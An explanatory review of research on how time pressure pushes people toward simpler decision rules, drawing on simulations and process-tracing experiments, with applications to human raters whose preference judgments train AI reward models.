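# Time pressure and the shift to simpler decision rules: from laboratory choice to the rating of AI answers

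## Choosing between options with several attributes, and what a deadline does

A multi-attribute choice is a choice between options that differ in several respects, such as flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, or job candidates who differ in experience and motivation. Psychologists and consumer researchers have found that people who are short of time work faster, look at less of the information and, under some conditions, use a different decision rule.

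The question now also arises in training AI systems, where developers pay people to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Those marks shape how the system later writes. AI answers also have several attributes, since an answer can be correct but incomplete, or thorough but hard to follow. If raters judge by a different rule when hurried, the system learns something different from them.

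### Decision rules

An attribute is a respect in which options differ and can be compared, such as price, or the correctness of an answer. A weight is how much an attribute counts in the overall judgment. Suppose a rater scores two AI answers, A and B, from 0 to 10 on three attributes:

| | Correctness (weight 0.5) | Completeness (weight 0.3) | Clarity (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 9 | 9 |
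| Answer B | 8 | 5 | 5 |

B contains fewer mistakes. A covers more and reads better.

Under the weighted additive rule, the rater multiplies each attribute value by its weight, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. A gets 3.0 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 7.5 and B gets 4.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 6.5, so the rater picks A. The rule is compensatory, meaning that strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. Here, A's completeness and clarity outweigh its errors. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) notes that decision theorists often recommend this rule as the proper way to choose, and uses it as the standard for judging every other rule.

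The equal-weight rule adds up each option's scores without weighting them. A wins again, 24 to 18. Tallying is cruder still, because the rater only counts the attributes that favour each option, which gives two for A and one for B. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) describes a similar rule, the majority of confirming dimensions, in which people compare two options attribute by attribute, keep the one that wins on more attributes, and compare it with the next option. With only two answers, this amounts to tallying.

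A rater who follows the lexicographic rule chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute, and considers the next attribute only to break a tie. Correctness has the largest weight, and B beats A on it by 8 to 6, so the rater chooses B, however complete A is. But B is worse than A by one point under the rater's own weights.

Take-the-best is the lexicographic rule for inferences, that is, for questions with a true answer that the person does not know. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set it out for the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

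1. If you recognise only one city, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue, meaning the one that most reliably points to the larger city. A typical cue is whether the city has a football team in the top league.
3. If one city has the feature and you cannot say the same of the other, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go to the next most valid cue. If the cues run out, guess.

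A rater could likewise compare A and B by inferring which answer an expert would approve. If the most valid cue were a correctness score of at least 7, the rater would choose B, because only B scores that high.

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, people go through the attributes in order of importance and drop every option that scores below a cutoff. The result can depend on the cutoff. If it is 7, answer A fails on correctness and B is left. If it is 6, both answers pass on correctness, but B then fails on completeness and A is left.

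Two other rules appear often in this literature. In satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed, a person considers one option at a time and accepts the first that meets every cutoff. With cutoffs of 5, both answers would pass, so the rater would choose whichever came first. The lexicographic semiorder is a lexicographic rule that treats small differences as ties. If a two-point gap on correctness counts as small, the rater moves on to completeness and picks A.

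So a simpler rule can reverse the choice, though it need not. In the lexicographic case, the rater switched to B by looking at correctness alone, which probably takes the most work to judge of the three attributes. Surface cues, which are features of a text that a reader can see without checking its content, such as length, formatting or confident tone, played no part. Evidence that hurried people simplify therefore does not yet show that they are swayed by long or confident answers. For that to happen, the hurried rater would have to choose by the attribute that is quickest to see instead of the one that matters most, or use the first to estimate the second. Most laboratory tasks cannot test this, because every attribute value is a number on a screen and takes about equally long to read.

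The rules also differ in the order in which people look up information. Someone using the weighted additive, equal-weight or satisficing rule works option by option, reading all of A's scores before turning to B. Someone using the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects works attribute by attribute, comparing A and B on correctness before looking at anything else. Researchers can observe this order through process tracing, which records what information people look at, in what order and for how long, to infer how they decide. The order also affects what a person knows when time runs out. Halfway through, someone reading option by option may know everything about A and nothing about B, which is one reason attribute-by-attribute rules hold up better in simulations with a time limit. Two long AI answers fit this scheme less neatly than a grid of numbers, because a rater can hardly compare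 them on correctness without reading both. Raters will therefore mostly read option by option, whatever rule they then use to choose.

### Trading accuracy against effort

*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) gives the best-known explanation of why people use so many decision rules. In their view, people know several rules and choose among them by balancing accuracy against effort. The same person may add up weighted scores for one purchase and eliminate options that miss a cutoff for the next. The book's third chapter, *Deciding how to decide*, presents using several rules as a sensible response to having limited processing capacity and more than one goal.

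Testing this requires a measure of effort. Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, simulated several rules and estimated the effort and accuracy of each. They measured effort by breaking each rule into elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option, and counting them. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B on three attributes. The weighted additive rule takes 23 operations if the rater rereads the weight before each score: 12 reads, 6 multiplications, 4 additions and 1 comparison of totals. The equal-weight rule takes 11. The lexicographic rule takes 8, with three reads and two comparisons to find the largest weight, then two reads and one comparison to find the better score on that attribute.

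Bettman, Johnson and Payne tested whether counting the operations in a decision rule predicts the effort people experience. They trained people to use six rules, one per session, on twenty problems with two to six options and two to four attributes, while a computer recorded each step and flagged departures from the rule. A count that weighted each type of operation by its difficulty predicted both response time and reported effort well. This supports the measure of effort, but because the experimenters prescribed the rules, the study doesn't show how people choose a rule on their own.

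Accuracy depends on the situation as well as the rule. In the example, let *w* be the weight on correctness, with the rest going to completeness and clarity. A trails by two points on correctness and leads by four on each of the others, so its lead in the weighted total is 4(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 4 − 6*w*. At *w* = 0.5 the lead is 1 point. Once *w* exceeds two thirds, B has the higher weighted total, and the lexicographic rater also chooses B with about a third of the work. An adaptive person would therefore use the lexicographic rule when one attribute dominates, and would be more wary of it when the weights are close together.

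In this account, time pressure changes which decision rule is worth using. A rule that takes 23 operations is of little use to someone with time for 10, so switching to a simpler rule may be the best option. Calling the switch a bias or a lapse assumes that the person could have done better in the time available.

### Three responses to time pressure

The usual list of responses goes back to work that was not about choice at all. Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, wrote about what happens when more information arrives than a system can handle. He believed that nerve cells, individuals and groups show similar performance curves under overload, and he thought it probable that this could explain some of the psychopathology of everyday life. Decision researchers took over his ideas about how people cope. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure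 on risky choice behavior*, applied them to hurried choices between gambles and reported two of the responses, filtration and acceleration. Payne, Bettman and Johnson, in their 1986 report, credited Ben Zur and Breznitz with identifying a change of strategy as well, and set out all three:

- Acceleration is processing the same information faster. The rater still reads all six scores and still does the sums, only with less care. A remains the likelier choice, but slips become more common. In other words choice consistency falls, this being how reliably a person's choices follow their own decision rule.
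- Filtration is looking at only part of the information, usually the part held most important. A rater who skips clarity but otherwise adds up as before gets 5.7 for A and 5.5 for B, and still picks A, barely. A rater who skips completeness too picks B.
- A strategy shift is a change from one decision rule to another, as distinct from running the same rule faster or with more errors. The rater who moves from the weighted additive to the lexicographic rule moves from A to B. At the extreme a person gives up on the information and picks at random, which the older literature calls avoidance.

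These definitions are easier to tell apart than the behaviour they describe. Filtration that leaves only correctness looks exactly like the lexicographic rule. A rater who still adds up all three attributes, but under pressure puts a weight of 0.7 on correctness, also chooses B. Researchers who see only the options and the choices will struggle to tell which process led to B. The consumer researcher Peter Wright made this point about his own field in 1974, and Payne and his co-authors gave it as their reason for recording what people look at.

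"Changing the rule" may not be the right description, however. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) treat a switch of rule as a large-scale change and filtration and acceleration as small-scale ones, and note that no research had established how the two levels relate. They side with the view that people seldom choose a complete rule and then follow it, and more often assemble a procedure from small operations as they go. If that is right, a strategy shift consists of many small adjustments that together look like a new rule. Maule and Summers also add two other responses to time pressure, which are disregarding the deadline and falling back on habit. Habit may matter a good deal for raters, who judge one pair of answers after another.

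### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Time pressure comes in two kinds, and they reward different behaviour. With a deadline, a person has a fixed period to gather information and gains nothing by finishing early, so a rater with 60 seconds per pair may as well use all 60.

Opportunity-cost time pressure comes from losing money or other gains with each second spent, without a fixed deadline. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996) studied this kind of pressure in *When time is money*, and under it people can go wrong by deciding too soon or too late. For example, a rater who earns 50 cents per comparison and has no time limit makes 15 dollars an hour at two minutes each and 30 dollars at one minute each, so every careful check of a fact costs the rater money. Whoever sets a deadline knows it is there, but an employer who pays per comparison and sets no time limit may believe that the raters are under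 no pressure.

### From raters' choices to a reward model

In a preference comparison, a rater judges which of two AI answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these judgments because many qualities of an answer cannot be checked against an answer key. Another reason is that judging is far easier than writing, as Nathan Lambert says in his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then use its scores to train the AI system itself.

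The usual method rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model assigns each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, its probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In practice, as Lambert explains, almost everyone reduces each judgment to "chosen" and "rejected", so the reason for the choice isn't recorded. A single score therefore combines correctness, tone, format and length with any effects of the rater's psychology and the screen's design.

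The effect of hurry on the reward model depends on whether it changes the raters' decision rule. If 100 raters all hold the weights in the table and use the weighted additive rule, but slip 30% of the time, 70 choose A and the fitted lead for A is 0.85. If hurry only raises their slip rate to 40%, the lead shrinks to 0.41 and A stays ahead. But if hurry moves enough of them to the lexicographic rule that 60 choose B, the lead becomes −0.41. The reward model then ranks B above A, and further training pushes the AI system towards answers like B. A developer can average out random slips by collecting more comparisons, but if the raters have changed their rule, more comparisons only make the reversed ranking look more certain.

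Some rules produce choices that no set of scores can reproduce. For example, a rater might treat gaps of up to two points on correctness as ties and then go by completeness. If we add an answer C, with 4 for correctness and 10 for completeness, this rater prefers A to B and C to A, but B to C, because B and C differ by more than two points on correctness. To match these choices, a reward model would have to score A above B, C above A and B above C, which is impossible. Lambert lists such cycles among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Another is that preferences depend on context, and the time available is part of the context.

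Whether surface cues sway raters is a separate question from whether time pressure makes those cues sway them more. Suppose that raters with unlimited time choose the longer of two equally good answers in 60 cases out of 100. Length then sways them, but the effect of time pressure is still unknown. To measure it, a researcher has to show the same pairs to raters who have, say, 30 seconds for each pair. If they choose the longer answer 75 times, the time limit has increased the influence of length. If they choose it 60 times again, length sways raters just as much when they have unlimited time. The figure could also fall. Maule and Summers cite laboratory studies in which time pressure weakened familiar biases, including the tendency to choose whichever option looks like a compromise between the others.

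## Computer simulations of decision rules that run out of time

If switching to a simpler rule is the best response to a short deadline, simple rules should lead to better choices than thorough ones when both have to stop early. A researcher can test this without human subjects by programming a computer with a decision rule, stopping it after a fixed number of steps, and scoring the option it has chosen by then.

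### Counting the steps

The steps are the elementary operations from the opening section, such as reading and adding, together with working out the difference between two values, moving to the next item, and announcing the choice. In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, Johnson and Payne wrote each rule as a short list of if-then instructions built from these operations. At every step the computer carries out the first instruction whose condition holds. Their program for finding the gamble with the highest expected value is the weighted additive rule with probabilities as weights, and it has three instructions:

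1. If no options are left, choose the best one so far.
2. If no values of the current option are left, compare its total with the best so far and keep the higher.
3. Otherwise read the next payoff, move to its probability, read that, multiply the two, add the result to the running total, and move on.

Instruction 3 takes six operations for each value. If instruction 2 adds two for each option, a choice between *n* options with *m* attributes takes 6*nm* + 2*n* operations. That makes 28 for two options with two attributes and 400 for eight options with eight, the same totals that Payne and colleagues report. Counted this way, answers A and B from the earlier example would take 40 operations instead of 23, mostly because moving from one item to the next now counts.

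These are minimum figures, because the programs add up partial results immediately and never have to recall anything from long-term memory, whereas a person who loses track has to go back. Johnson and Payne also doubted that people literally multiply. Someone might instead raise or lower a score slightly according to how much it matters.

### Scoring the choice

Relative accuracy measures how much of the possible improvement over a random choice a rule achieves:

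relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the weighted additive choice − value of a random choice)

"Value" here is the weighted total, so the weighted additive rule scores 1 by definition and random choice scores 0. If answers A and B have totals of 7.5 and 6.5, and a poor answer D has a total of 4, a random choice is worth 6 on average. A rule that picks B therefore scores (6.5 − 6) / (7.5 − 6), or 0.33. Johnson and Payne wanted a measure that gave some credit for near misses, unlike an older one that counted only how often a rule found the best option and would have treated B and D as equally wrong.

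With only two options, the average value of a random choice is halfway between those of A and B, so the better answer scores 1 and the worse one −1, with no scores in between.

### Ten rules and three time limits

Payne and colleagues simulated ten decision rules. Seven are the rules from the opening section: weighted additive, equal-weight, lexicographic, lexicographic semiorder, elimination by aspects, satisficing, and the majority of confirming dimensions. They added random choice as a baseline and two combined rules, which eliminate by aspects until three or fewer options remain and then apply either the weighted additive or the majority rule.

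The problems had 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1,000. The weights were either nearly equal or very unequal. In gambles generated by the same method, typical weights for four attributes are 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.28 when nearly equal, and 0.03, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.86 when very unequal. Half of the conditions excluded dominated options, which are worse than some other option on every attribute. The computer could use up to 50, 100 or 150 operations, or as many as it needed. With two settings for the cutoffs, this made 288 conditions of 200 problems each, or 57,600 problems for every rule.

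When the operations ran out, the weighted additive, equal-weight and majority programs chose the best option so far, and the lexicographic, elimination and satisficing programs picked at random from the options they had not yet eliminated.

The table gives relative accuracy with dominated options allowed, averaged over all problem sizes.

| Rule | Operations needed | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 operations | Nearly equal weights, no limit | Nearly equal weights, 50 operations |
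|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal-weight | 85 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | 105 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Majority of confirming dimensions | 148 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

With no time limit and unequal weights, the lexicographic rule achieves 90% of the possible gain with less than 40% of the work. Under the tightest limit, the weighted additive rule does very badly. The best rule is then elimination by aspects if the weights are unequal and the equal-weight rule if they are not, so a person in a hurry still has to know whether the weights are unequal to choose well.

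Milder limits give much less reason to change rules. With 150 operations, the weighted additive rule scores 0.91, about the same as the lexicographic rule at its best. With 100, it scores 0.80, which is below the lexicographic rule's 0.90 when the weights are unequal but above its 0.69 when they are nearly equal.

With unequal weights, elimination by aspects scores 0.66 without a limit and 0.76 with a limit of 150 operations. The limit is very unlikely to have improved the score, and the gap is well beyond the sampling error of about 0.03, so the two runs probably differ in some other way, perhaps in the cutoff. Measured from 0.76, the rule loses 0.11 at the tightest limit, which is still much less than the 0.72 that the weighted additive rule loses.

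Excluding dominated options leaves only problems with trade-offs, and several shortcuts then do poorly even with unlimited time. The equal-weight rule falls from 0.89 to 0.41 with nearly equal weights and from 0.67 to 0.27 with unequal ones, and the majority rule drops below 0.1. The lexicographic rule hardly changes. These problems are relevant to rating AI answers because raters' rules could disagree only on pairs where neither answer is better in every respect.

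### Why a quick look at everything wins

The weighted additive rule collapses mostly because it needs so many operations. Scoring one option takes 14 operations if there are two attributes, 32 if there are five, and 50 if there are eight. A limit of 50 operations is therefore enough to score three options with two attributes, but only one with five or eight. In six of the nine problem sizes, the program has scored only one option when it has to stop, and choosing that option is no better than picking at random.

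This leaves three sizes in which the rule gains anything. It finishes when there are two options with two attributes. With five or eight options and two attributes, it picks the best of the three options it has scored, which yields about 75% and 64% of the possible gain, respectively, if the totals are evenly spread. The average over all nine sizes is 0.27, close to the 0.28 in the simulation.

A program that goes attribute by attribute spends the same 50 operations differently. It learns one thing about every option, or at least about many of them. How much that one thing is worth depends on the weights. If attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, choosing by the most important attribute alone gives a relative accuracy of roughly

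*w*₁ / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₘ²)

where *w*₁ is the largest weight. For the very unequal weights quoted above this is 0.99, and for the nearly equal ones 0.56. For a rater with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 0.81. Such a rater, judging on correctness alone, would agree with their own full weighted sum in about four pairs out of five.

All of this assumes that people look at the attribute that matters most. The version of elimination by aspects in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* ignored the weights and reached a relative accuracy of about 0.30. The later version, which takes the attributes in order of importance, averaged 0.65. Payne and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to that ordering, although the gambles also differed between the two simulations. A hurried rater who screens answers by whatever is easiest to see would be closer to the earlier version.

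### Pairs

Raters usually compare two answers, and the simulation gives much less reason to simplify with so few options. With two options and two attributes, the weighted additive rule needs 28 operations and the lexicographic rule about 21. Both fit within the tightest limit, and the simpler rule saves only about a quarter of the work. Eliminating options first and then weighing the rest saves nothing, because the combined rule goes straight to the weighted additive stage when there are fewer than four options.

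Pairs with more attributes take more work to compare. The weighted additive rule needs 64 operations for a pair with five attributes and 100 for a pair with eight. A program that stops at 50 has scored one option but not finished the other, so the "best so far" is whichever option came first. In a rating task, this would appear as a preference for the answer on the left or at the top, which is a different distortion from a preference for long or confident answers.

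A rater who has read only one of two answers can still pick the better one three times out of four, if they know what a typical answer is like and both answers come from the same pool. They do this by choosing the answer they read if it is better than the median, and the unread one otherwise. So the simulation probably overstates the damage from stopping halfway through a pair.

Counting operations also understates how much time a shortcut can save. When Bettman and colleagues timed their trained subjects on pairs with two attributes, the weighted additive rule took 18.4 seconds on average, the equal-weight rule 12.7 and the lexicographic rule 8.7. The lexicographic rule needs three quarters as many operations as the weighted additive rule but took less than half the time, mainly because it avoids multiplication. Each multiplication took an estimated 2.23 seconds, compared with 1.19 for reading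 a value.

But it's unclear how far this saving applies to rating AI answers, because raters do not normally multiply scores by weights, and presumably spend most of their time reading and checking. If checking one answer for correctness takes 60 seconds, and judging its completeness and its clarity takes another 5 seconds each, a full comparison of two answers takes 140 seconds. Comparing them on correctness alone takes 120 seconds, so the lexicographic rule saves 14%. Under these assumptions, a rater who is very short of time gains little from that rule and has to leave text unread or judge by something other than correctness, such as length, which takes perhaps two seconds to compare.

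### How far the assumptions hold

Payne and colleagues assumed that every operation takes the same amount of time, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification. Timing data from an experiment by Bettman and colleagues support this. An unweighted count of all operations accounted for 75% of the variation in response times, no more than a count of only the values people had read. Giving each type of operation its own duration raised the figure to 84%, and letting those durations differ between people raised it to 90%.

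With realistic durations, the weighted additive rule would probably run out of time even sooner, because it is the only basic rule that multiplies, and multiplying is slow. That is reassuring for the simulation's main result, but the comparison between the simpler rules is less secure. In *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1986) estimated the time for one elimination at between 0.01 and 1.80 seconds, depending on whether they analysed whole decisions or smaller parts of them. Comparisons and eliminations tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how long either takes. Later experiments also found that people can be slow at take-the-best, although it needs few operations.

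The programs apply each rule without error, but people make mistakes. Bettman and colleagues counted errors on 12% of trials, even though they had trained their subjects and set no deadline. Elimination by aspects produced 32% of these errors and the weighted additive rule 27%. Each of the six rules had the same number of trials, so people made errors on roughly 24% of the trials with elimination by aspects and 20% with the weighted additive rule. Elimination by aspects, which did best in the simulation with unequal weights, was therefore also the rule that people most often got wrong. Errors depended on the size of the problem as well as on the number of operations. The researchers attributed the effect of size to "bookkeeping", such as remembering which options have been eliminated. This matters less for pairs, because there is little to remember with only two options.

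How the programs stop also affects the comparison. A lexicographic program that runs out of operations while searching for the highest score on an attribute picks an option at random, even if it has already read some of the scores. A person would surely choose the best of the options checked so far. The lexicographic rule would probably have scored more than 0.59 if it had done the same, as the weighted additive rule does.

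These results don't show that people switch rules in the way that works best in the simulation, so the same report then describes experiments that record what people look at under a deadline.

### Deriving the rule from the cost of thinking

The 1986 simulation compared a list of rules that researchers had already thought of. Later theory starts from what time is worth and works out which rule a person ought to use. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, define the value of applying a rule to a problem as the expected utility of the resulting choice minus the cost of reaching it. They take that cost to be mainly the time the rule needs, *T*, multiplied by what a unit of time is worth, *c*:

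value of using a rule = expected utility of its choice − *c* × *T*

It follows that a person should move from a thorough rule to a quick one as soon as

*c* > (*U*_thorough − *U*_quick) / (*T*_thorough − *T*_quick)

In the times given above for pairs, the weighted additive rule takes 9.7 seconds longer than the lexicographic rule. If its choices are worth 10 cents more on average, it is worth using as long as the chooser's time is worth less than about one cent a second, or 37 dollars an hour. A rater who earns the same whichever answer they mark makes no extra money by using the weighted additive rule. If their time is worth anything, the quickest rule is then the better choice, unless they care about the result or expect someone to check it.

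A thorough decision rule is worth using in full if it can be finished before a fixed deadline. Otherwise, its value depends only on how good a choice it gives when interrupted, which the simulation measured.

People can't do this calculation before every choice. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a full cost-benefit analysis would usually take longer than applying the most accurate rule, and that deciding how to decide could go on for ever. They propose that people learn from experience instead. After each problem, people have some idea of its features, such as the number of options, and of which rule they used, how well it worked and how long it took. They learn from this to predict how accurate and how slow each rule will be on a new problem, and they choose the one with the best balance of accuracy and speed.

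Earlier learning models assumed that people find out which rule works best on average in a given environment. Lieder and Griffiths (2015) argue in *When to use which heuristic* that such models can explain how people adapt when all the problems are alike, but not how they switch rules from one decision to the next. Raters see a question about medication followed by a request for a poem, so switching would matter to them. However, the paper's theory requires people to learn how well their choices turned out. A rater who gets no feedback can tell how much time a shortcut saves but not how much accuracy it loses, and would presumably drift towards shortcuts even without a deadline.

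Researchers still disagree about how much of this is learned in advance. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum propose that people combine what they have learned with a limited amount of on-the-spot thinking about strategies.

### Letting a computer find the rules

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) drops the list of rules and treats a decision as a series of small steps. At each step, a person either pays to look at one more piece of information or stops and chooses. A learning algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most after subtracting the cost of looking.

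The task was to choose between six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. The probabilities were visible, but the payoffs stayed hidden until someone clicked on them. The researchers varied the fee per click, the size of the stakes and how unequal the probabilities were across 50 conditions. They ran the algorithm on all of them and gave the same conditions to 2,368 people, who made 20 choices each.

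The algorithm rediscovered the weighted additive rule and take-the-best, and found two rules that nobody had described before. One checks only the most probable outcome's payoff in each gamble, one gamble at a time, and stops at the first that is good enough. The other starts the same way and then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

The algorithm mostly used the weighted additive rule when looking was free, and almost never used it once there was a fee. As the fee rose further, it relied less on take-the-best and on the rule with the extra check, and more on stopping at the first good payoff. People shifted in the same direction, clicking less as the fee rose and working more by attribute and less by option.

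A rater using the most frugal of these rules on a pair of AI answers would check the first for correctness and, if it seemed good enough, choose it without opening the second. This again predicts an advantage for the first answer, but here because the rater sensibly saves time rather than because they had to stop halfway.

People earned 57.1% as many points as the algorithm and made 3.8 fewer clicks on average. The largest part of the shortfall, 37%, came from choosing at random when looking at something first would have been worthwhile, which the algorithm never did. Krueger and colleagues estimate that hidden costs, such as the effort of moving the mouse and taking in the numbers, could explain another 23%. So people can look at too little even without a deadline, and some choices that seem to follow a simple rule may be random.

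Paying per click resembles opportunity-cost time pressure more than a deadline. But each click cost the same regardless of what it revealed, so this task, like most laboratory tasks, cannot test whether people turn to the information that is quickest to see.

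## Experiments that record which information people use under a deadline

To test whether hurried people switch to simpler rules, the first researchers mostly inferred the rules from people's judgments. Later researchers recorded what people looked at before they chose.

### Weights inferred from judgments

A researcher can infer how much weight people give each attribute by asking them to rate a series of described options, then calculating which weights best reproduce the ratings. If the weights change when time is short, the deadline has affected how people judge the options.

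The best-known work of this kind is Peter Wright's 1974 study of what he called harassed decision makers. According to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019), Wright found that people under heavy time pressure used fewer attributes and gave more weight to negative ones.

Ola Svenson, Anne Edland and Paul Slovic found the opposite in 1990. Hurried people in their experiment shifted towards a strategy that favoured positive information, according to Edland's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Choices and Judgments of Candidates*. The descriptions in that experiment had gaps, so Edland designed a follow-up with complete descriptions to see whether the same shift would occur.

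Maule and Summers think both results occur because hurried people concentrate on whatever matters most for the choice at hand, which was the bad news in some studies and the good news in others. This is plausible, and Payne and colleagues cite three studies, two of them by Wright, in which the most important information gained weight under time pressure. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence of what mattered most is what people concentrated on. Researchers have to measure importance separately, preferably before they impose the deadline.

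Zakay and Wooler (1984) tested whether time pressure worsens choices. Sixty people made buying decisions with and without time pressure, and with and without training in a compensatory rule. Under time pressure, people less often chose the option with the highest additive value, and the training helped only those who had enough time. The simulations suggest this could be because someone who has learned the weighted additive rule but cannot finish it may do no better than someone who never learned it. But people could also have made fewer "correct" choices because they kept using the rule and made more mistakes.

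Fitted weights are just as ambiguous. The rater from the opening section gives correctness, completeness and clarity weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the fitted weights become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 under a deadline, the rater may still be adding up all three scores, with more emphasis on correctness. Or the rater may use the original weights for half of the answers and judge the other half on correctness alone. The average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, and the other two weights halve, so both explanations predict the same fitted weights.

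If a hurried rater scores a third of the answers at random, all three fitted weights shrink by about a third, even though the rater judges the rest as before. So van der Vegt and colleagues claim more than fitted weights can show when they write that Wright's subjects changed their strategy.

### Recording the search itself

In 1986, Payne and colleagues knew of only one study that had used process tracing on choices under time pressure, Ben Zur and Breznitz's *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*. Thirty-six people chose between two gambles at a time, with a limit of 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Each gamble had an amount to win, an amount to lose and a probability for each, and people could look these up in any order. Each pair had eight figures, so the 8-second limit left about a second per figure.

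With 8 seconds to choose, people spent more time looking at what they could lose and how likely they were to lose it. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at the possible gains. They also took fewer risks under the 8-second limit than under the other two limits, and what they looked at was related to what they chose. The two gambles in each pair had the same expected value, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure made the choices worse.

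The attention to losses fits Wright's findings, but it doesn't show that hurry generally makes people cautious. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 results from 83 papers because earlier studies had disagreed so much. They looked for an explanation in factors such as the kind of time limit and how noticeable and severe the possible losses were.

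Payne and colleagues recorded the search in more detail with a computer program called Mouselab, which shows a grid of closed boxes with a figure behind each one. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so a person can see only one figure at a time. The program records which boxes the person opens, in what order and for how long, to the nearest sixtieth of a second. The researchers estimated that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace depends mainly on how long people take to decide where to look.

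Each problem in their experiments was a choice between four gambles, each with four possible outcomes. Each outcome had the same probability in all four gambles, so the probabilities served as attribute weights. Here is one of the sets, with expected values added. Participants did not see the expected values and had to open a box to see any other figure.

| | 3% chance | 2% chance | 9% chance | 86% chance | Expected value |
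|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $5.41 | $8.39 | $7.43 | $7.76 | $7.67 |
| Gamble 2 | $8.99 | $7.29 | $2.05 | $7.78 | $7.29 |
| Gamble 3 | $1.48 | $3.53 | $1.79 | $7.06 | $6.35 |
| Gamble 4 | $1.21 | $2.09 | $0.81 | $7.88 | $6.93 |

Someone using the lexicographic rule would find the 86% column, compare its four payoffs, and choose gamble 4. That choice is slightly worse than picking at random, because gamble 4 pays only 12 cents more than gamble 1 in that column and far less in the others. A lexicographic semiorder that ignores differences of less than 50 cents would treat gambles 1, 2 and 4 as tied, go on to the 9% column, and find the best gamble. So even when the weights are very unequal, a good shortcut sometimes has to include a second column.

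To summarise the order of search, Payne and colleagues used an index that compares two kinds of move between boxes:

index = (moves within an option − moves within an attribute) / (moves within an option + moves within an attribute)

A person who reads across the row for gamble 1 and then the row for gamble 2 gets +1, while a person who reads down the 86% column gets −1. The score ignores moves that change both the gamble and the outcome, as well as opening the same box twice in a row.

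### Fifteen seconds and twenty-five seconds

Sixteen students at Duke University took part in the first experiment. They saw twenty sets of gambles, half with nearly equal probabilities and half with very unequal ones. Each set appeared once without a time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds, in random order. In pilot studies, people had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. A clock in the corner of the screen slowly disappeared, and when it was gone the computer beeped and the boxes stayed shut. At the end, the researchers picked one of the problems at random and played the gamble the student had chosen, for real money.

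The second experiment had the same design, with ten students and a 25-second limit. The table gives averages over both types of gamble. Relative accuracy, the measure used in the simulations, is 1 for choosing the highest expected value and 0 for choosing at random.

| | No limit (16 people) | 15 seconds (same people) | No limit (10 people) | 25 seconds (same people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
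| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relative accuracy, first half | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Relative accuracy, second half | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

With 15 seconds, people clearly sped up. They had boxes open for 8.1 seconds on average and looked at nearly 17 figures in that time, compared with the 12 or so they would have seen at their unhurried pace. The grid has 20 boxes, counting the probabilities, so the typical hurried student left at least three unopened. People also filtered, spending a larger share of the time on the likeliest outcome. The share spent on the probabilities rose too, from 25% to 29%, which is consistent with filtration because people have to find out which outcome is likeliest before they can concentrate on it.

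The evidence for a strategy shift is that the index fell from −0.22 to −0.28, meaning that moves by attribute rose from 61 to 64 in every 100. If the deadline had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). That p-value is probably too low, because the test treated the 640 choices as independent although they came from only 16 students. If the students differed in how they reacted to the deadline, it is less certain that another group would show the same shift. Payne and colleagues also found that people spread their time less evenly over the four outcomes when hurried, which supports a shift but could equally be the result of filtration.

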